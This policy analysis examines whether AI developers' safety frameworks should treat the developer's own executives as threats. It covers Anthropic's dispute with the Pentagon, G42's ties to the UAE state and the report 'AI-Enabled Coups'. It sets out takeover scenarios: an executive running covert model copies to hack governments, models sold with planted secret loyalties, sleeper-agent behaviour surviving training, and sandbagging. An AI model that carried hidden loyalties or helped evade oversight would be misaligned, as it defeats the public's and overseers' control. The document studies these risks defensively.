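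On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling left US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by 24 November.

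Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader description than the two prohibitions the court described. He may have meant Anthropic's general terms, or the scope of the prohibitions may be in dispute. He also said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", but Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the department had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

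### G42 and the United Arab Emirates

Anthropic could refuse its government customer because the company and the government were clearly separate. Company and state are less clearly separate at G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, has chaired the company. He could therefore have an interest in the same model in three roles, as a representative of its owner, a potential customer and a senior state official.

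G42's framework is among the more complete on paper. METR looks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for weights and conditions for halting development, and G42 is one of six companies whose frameworks include them all, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's count measures which subjects a framework covers, not whether the company's decision-makers are independent of a customer they may have to refuse.

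G42 tracks two dangers, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Its biological threshold covers help for novices and help with designing new weapons that could do substantially more damage. The part about new weapons isn't limited to particular actors, so it would cover a state programme. But G42's safeguards for external products work best if the company, its customers and its attackers are separate groups.

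Three hypothetical requests show where these safeguards might fail.

- **A ministry asks for a model that can attack another country's computer networks.** This falls within offensive cybersecurity, and the ministry is formally an outside customer. G42's safeguards should apply unless it treats the state as a trusted user or the work as internal.
- **A security agency wants a model that can identify critics of the government from their writing.** Neither of the two tracked dangers covers this, so G42 could follow its framework fully and still supply the model. Any protection would have to come from a contract, a usage policy or the law.
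- **The chairman asks for an unrestricted version for use inside G42.** Safeguards for external products would not cover it. The security controls might not help either, since nobody would be stealing the model.

Of the three requests, only the cyber request would clearly fall under the framework, and the outcome would then depend on the people who apply it. The senior officials on G42's governance board may be willing to refuse a dangerous request, but they would be refusing the state that their chairman serves.

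The international promises behind the frameworks don't solve this problem. The home government's role under the Seoul commitments could provide an outside check on the judgement of a company that is independent of the state, but G42's check could come from the same circle of officials as its chairman and its customer. A reviewer from another country, with access to G42's government contracts and the right to publish criticism, would be better placed to question a sale to the state, though the state would have to allow the review.

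## Arguments for and against leaving the developer out of the threat model

G42 could sell a government a tool for identifying the government's critics without breaking its own framework, because political repression is not among the harms the company tracks. Companies with no ties to a state have similar gaps. A developer's early choice of which harms count as catastrophic largely determines who can appear in its threat model. A developer that counts only mass death will look for people who might build a pathogen, but one that also counts the end of free elections has to consider anyone who could use a model to gain power, including its own leaders.

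### Which harms count

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a footnote, Anthropic described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but outside the policy's scope.

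In the same version, Anthropic listed misuse by "internal users (compromised or malicious)" among the risks of using a model and planned controls on internal use at ASL-3. The threat model therefore covered, from the beginning, an employee who used Claude to help build a weapon. It probably did not cover an executive who used Claude to gain control of a government, because much of the harm would have come through politics. Anthropic could leave this case out without making any decision about executives.

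OpenAI also counts deaths and dollars, and adds grave injuries. It tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which Meta's framework partly inspired:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model would lead to harm on the scale OpenAI has set.
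4. **Net new:** the actor could not have achieved the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

None of these criteria depends on whether the actor works for OpenAI. But damage to political institutions counts only if it also causes deaths, injuries or economic loss on a huge scale. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, it also said that many of the problems need solutions at "a systemic or societal level", which is similar to Anthropic's reason for setting aside societal processes.

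Defining harm by deaths and financial losses is practical because people with opposing politics can usually agree on whether an attack killed thousands. They may never agree on whether a company has too much influence. A developer that tracked "excessive power" would have to make political judgements that nobody elected it to make. The narrower definition avoids this problem, but it also excludes bloodless coups.

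In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the numbers and now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Its threshold for automated research also refers to rapid disruption of the global balance of power. An executive's seizure of a major government would fit this language, although a takeover of a small country might not. The broader definition is consistent with Anthropic's recommendation in the same version that developers guard against insiders up to the chief executive.

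The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less freedom to choose which risks to assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A developer's leaders could use a model for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, but none of the four risks specifically covers misuse by the people who control a model.

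Signatories must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being among the types of risk they must consider, and gives harm to democratic processes as an example. They must then develop scenarios for each risk they identify. A signatory would struggle to argue that an AI-assisted coup falls outside these types. But each developer compiles its own list of specific risks, so it could include foreign interference in elections without considering what its own executives might do.

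While experts were drafting the Code, representatives of the AI Act's co-legislators complained to the European Commission that a draft had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they said they had never intended this. The final Code requires developers to look for such risks, but guarantees an assessment only for the four risks it names.

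### The case for looking outward

Anthropic and OpenAI give no general argument in their frameworks for leaving their own leaders out of the threat model. But their reasons for narrower choices, together with some common-sense points about companies, make a serious case for doing so.

Outsiders far outnumber employees, and the developer knows little about most of them. If any one person with access could cause a catastrophe, the number of people with access matters a great deal, as it does with uplift for novices.

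The number of people who might try to cause harm matters less for a seizure of power, which depends more on how much each of them could achieve. A hundred million customers with ordinary accounts could not take over a government together, because they have no common plan and the developer limits what each account can do. One executive, however, could direct a large share of the company's computing power towards a single goal.

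Developers also have more ways to control their staff than to control their customers. They can interview applicants, check their backgrounds, monitor their work and dismiss them. Executives face the same criminal law as everyone else and have a great deal to lose.

However, company leaders mostly vet the people below them. A company may check a new engineer's background carefully, but its founders were there before the checks began. Criminal law also deters someone planning to seize power only if the courts and police stay independent, and success could end that independence. Some of the preparations might be legal too. A chief executive doesn't necessarily commit a crime by keeping the best model inside the company, assigning it to a confidential project or replacing staff with AI agents.

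A more practical argument is that a company's own policy can do little to restrain the people who write it. An executive who is willing to overthrow a government will not hesitate to break a safety framework, and at OpenAI the chief executive can also change the framework unless the board intervenes. A promise to control the chief executive might do harm if it persuaded regulators that they need not act.

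This is a good argument for outside enforcement, but it doesn't justify leaving leaders out of the threat model. Companies routinely write financial rules that bind their executives, and pay outside auditors to check the accounts. An employee who saw the chief executive using an unlogged model could also cite a written rule when reporting it, and a regulator could ask for evidence that the company enforces the rule. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a developer states openly how much risk it will accept, any later weakening is visible. Similarly, if a company published a rule on executives and later deleted it, outsiders could see the change.

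Developers can also say that they deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the most important measures against catastrophe, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI likewise has safeguards against many harms too small for its framework. This focus helps because a framework that covered every possible harm could distract staff from the few that might require them to stop development.

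But a safety framework, unlike most other policies, links a measured capability to a required response. A usage policy can forbid customers from undermining an election, but it doesn't normally require the company to test whether a new model would help its own leaders do so. Claude's constitution does address illegitimate power, but it relies on a model that the company can retrain.

Developers also explain their omissions poorly. When Stelling and colleagues graded how well twelve companies justified leaving risks out, none scored above 50 per cent and five scored zero. If a company relies on another policy to guard against its own leaders, it should at least name that policy and explain how it would work.

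### The case for including the developer

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for treating AI developers as a possible threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They worry about leaders of AI projects as well as heads of state and military commanders.

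Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A political leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty and supply them to the armed forces. Senior people in a company or government could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

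Part of their argument is that insiders can use a new model before the public, sometimes without its usual restrictions. Leaders can also decide how long to delay a release and how much computing power an internal project receives. This head start may not matter much if progress is slow, but it could become very valuable if AI speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement helps show why. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a company kept each new model private for 12 weeks, its insiders would be about 0.6 of a generation ahead of the public at the 2024 pace and three generations ahead at the faster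 pace.

Competition would reduce this advantage. If several companies have similar models, an executive at one of them would face rivals and governments with comparable tools. That is some reassurance while the leading companies are close in capability, but automated research might let one pull ahead, and rivals cannot respond to a plan they don't know about.

Another part of the argument is that anyone trying to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and engineers to keep essential systems running. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this check, especially if the person seizing power had trained them to obey.

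However, AI companies do not have armies. A large group of AI agents might break into government networks, but it couldn't occupy a parliament building. Davidson and his co-authors answer that a company could build a secret loyalty into the autonomous weapons or military software it sells to a state. This is possible in principle, but the company would have to win the contracts, get the system through military testing and keep the loyalty undetected until it was used. Anthropic's experiment with sleeper agents shows that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but this is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that it could deceive a defence ministry.

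The paper also raises a concern about who controls the safeguards, since monitoring does little to stop a chief executive who controls the response to an alert. Independent approval would help more. Suppose an executive needs three people's consent to run a private project, and each has a one in ten chance of agreeing to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is one in 1,000. But an executive who can replace anyone who refuses may eventually find three people who will agree.

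A sceptic could reply that someone must have the final say. A board can fail, and a government that inspects AI companies might itself want to misuse their models. No arrangement completely avoids this problem, but a company can make a conspiracy harder by dividing authority among people who don't depend on one another. Davidson and his co-authors recommend enforceable rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to frontier systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

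The likelihood of such a seizure of power is very uncertain. The executive would have to want power, have a sufficiently capable model, keep the project secret, gain control of important systems and overcome the state's response. If each of these five steps has a 20 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 0.03 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 3 per cent. There is little evidence for choosing between these figures.

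This uncertainty is a reason for caution about strong claims, but the threats that companies already track are uncertain too. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies zero on whether they state, in numbers, the combination of severity and probability they would accept. Developers that can plan for a novel pathogen without stating its probability can do the same for a dishonest chief executive.

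Critics may also object that no test can measure an executive's intentions. This is true, but developers don't measure their customers' intentions either. They test what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. To cover insiders, they could also test their own controls, for example by checking whether auditors can find a loyalty that another team has planted in a model, or whether staff could run a large project without it appearing in the logs.

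Another worry is that attention to executives will take time away from misaligned models. But the two problems are connected, because an executive who replaced human colleagues with AI agents would also remove people who might notice that the agents had their own goals. The executive would also have to give the agents a great deal of power, which could make it easier for a misaligned model to take control.

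How seriously a developer should treat its own leaders as a threat therefore depends on what the model can do. If a model can teach a novice to make a known pathogen but cannot carry out long projects, outsiders are the more urgent concern. Leaders become a greater concern if a model can do the work of a large research team, because the person who controls many copies gains far more than an ordinary customer. Anthropic similarly recommends controls on insiders only for automated research. But a developer would need to set up independent approval and logging before it had such a model, since an executive could use the model to get around incomplete controls.

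### An executive with a secret AI workforce

OpenAI's five criteria are one test of whether this threat would qualify for a safety framework. Suppose a chief executive wants lasting control of the government and secretly uses a tenth of the company's computing power to run 100,000 copies of an unreleased model that doesn't refuse requests. The copies collect compromising material about officials, break into government networks and put a hidden loyalty into a model the company sells to the state.

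OpenAI applies the criteria to capabilities, and the relevant one here is a model's ability to carry out large, coordinated covert projects for one person.

| Criterion | Does the scenario meet it? | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Whether hacking and hidden loyalties would be enough to control a state |
| Measurable | Partly | Whether capability tests are useful when the danger also depends on secrecy and authority |
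| Severe | Yes, if the takeover leads to mass violence or economic collapse | Whether a bloodless takeover counts |
| Net new | Probably | How much an executive could already have done in 2021 with spies, lobbyists and hired hackers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably, if the takeover succeeds | Whether the public could still reverse a gradual takeover |

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to meet because OpenAI requires only an identifiable path to harm, with no minimum probability. OpenAI already considers part of the scenario in its description of the Critical cyber threshold, which warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. An executive acting alone could be such an actor.

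The scenario also does well on OpenAI's test of novelty, which covers whether the outcome was already possible at that scale, at that cost and "by that threat actor". In 2021, an executive could not have imposed their will on a country by force, as a government with an army could. Wealthy people could already buy political influence, but they needed many human helpers to run a secret campaign of this size.

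Severity is harder to judge. OpenAI's wording requires only one plausible threat model with severe harm, and a takeover that started a civil war could easily kill thousands of people. On that reading, the capability qualifies. But OpenAI may read the criterion more strictly, since it decided that persuasion did not fit even though a propaganda campaign could conceivably lead to mass violence too. A quiet takeover that kept the economy running might never meet OpenAI's definition, even if it permanently ended democratic government.

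The most serious difficulty with including the developer in the threat model is measuring the risk. OpenAI can test how well a model finds software flaws, works without supervision or coordinates with other copies, but the same model would be much less dangerous in a company where nobody could secretly run 100,000 copies. A capability test cannot detect that difference, so OpenAI would also need to examine its own organisation.

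OpenAI could reply that it doesn't need a separate category because its cyber category covers the break-ins and its safeguards for Critical models have to withstand malicious insiders. This is a reasonable answer to the hacking concern, but it addresses less of the rest of the scenario. OpenAI's worry about self-improvement is that humans will lose control of an AI system, and in this scenario a human is fully in control.

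OpenAI could also make the scenario a Research Category, a label it uses for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. Sandbagging, when a model hides its abilities during tests, is already one. For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, improve its measurements and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and considers whether to recommend changes. Here, its members would be studying a threat from the leaders who appointed them, so OpenAI would have good reason to involve outsiders.

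### What independent reviews look for

Independent reviewers could press companies to address this gap, but the most detailed review does not cover it directly. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

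None of the 65 criteria covers whether a developer treats its own employees or executives as possible threat actors. The criterion on known risks lists cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control as the main risks for chatbots, but omits concentration of power. A company could therefore do well on this criterion without considering what its leaders might do with a model.

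The study's definitions also fit outsiders better than people inside the company. Stelling and colleagues describe a threat actor by type, with "state, non-state, skill level" as examples, and do not mention the person's position in the company. They define deployment measures as safeguards against *unauthorised* use, which fits a customer who jailbreaks a model much better than a chief executive who can authorise almost any use. They mention insiders mainly in connection with "insider threat programs", which they count among the measures that protect model weights.

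Several of the governance criteria would still make misconduct by leaders harder. The table shows the four that come closest.

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can speak up about violations | 90% | 6 |
| A board committee oversees risk decisions | 90% | 7 |
| Designated people can challenge management | 50% | 5 |
| Internal auditors take part in AI governance | 50% | 7 |

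Stelling and colleagues include independent oversight partly because it can stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They are thinking of leaders who make bad decisions under pressure, but the same structures could also expose a leader who acted in bad faith. However, the scores measure what a company has written down, which they warn may not reflect what it does. G42 scored 90 per cent on both its speak-up culture and its use of outside auditors, even though its chairman has been a senior official of the state that employees might need to complain about.

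Scores like these may influence what companies write. Stelling and colleagues hope that public comparisons will encourage developers to adopt one another's best practices, and they suggest detailed improvements. Under the current criteria, a company would get no direct credit for naming its chief executive as a possible misuser. Reviewers could change this by asking who inside the company could misuse its most capable model and which safeguards those people cannot switch off.
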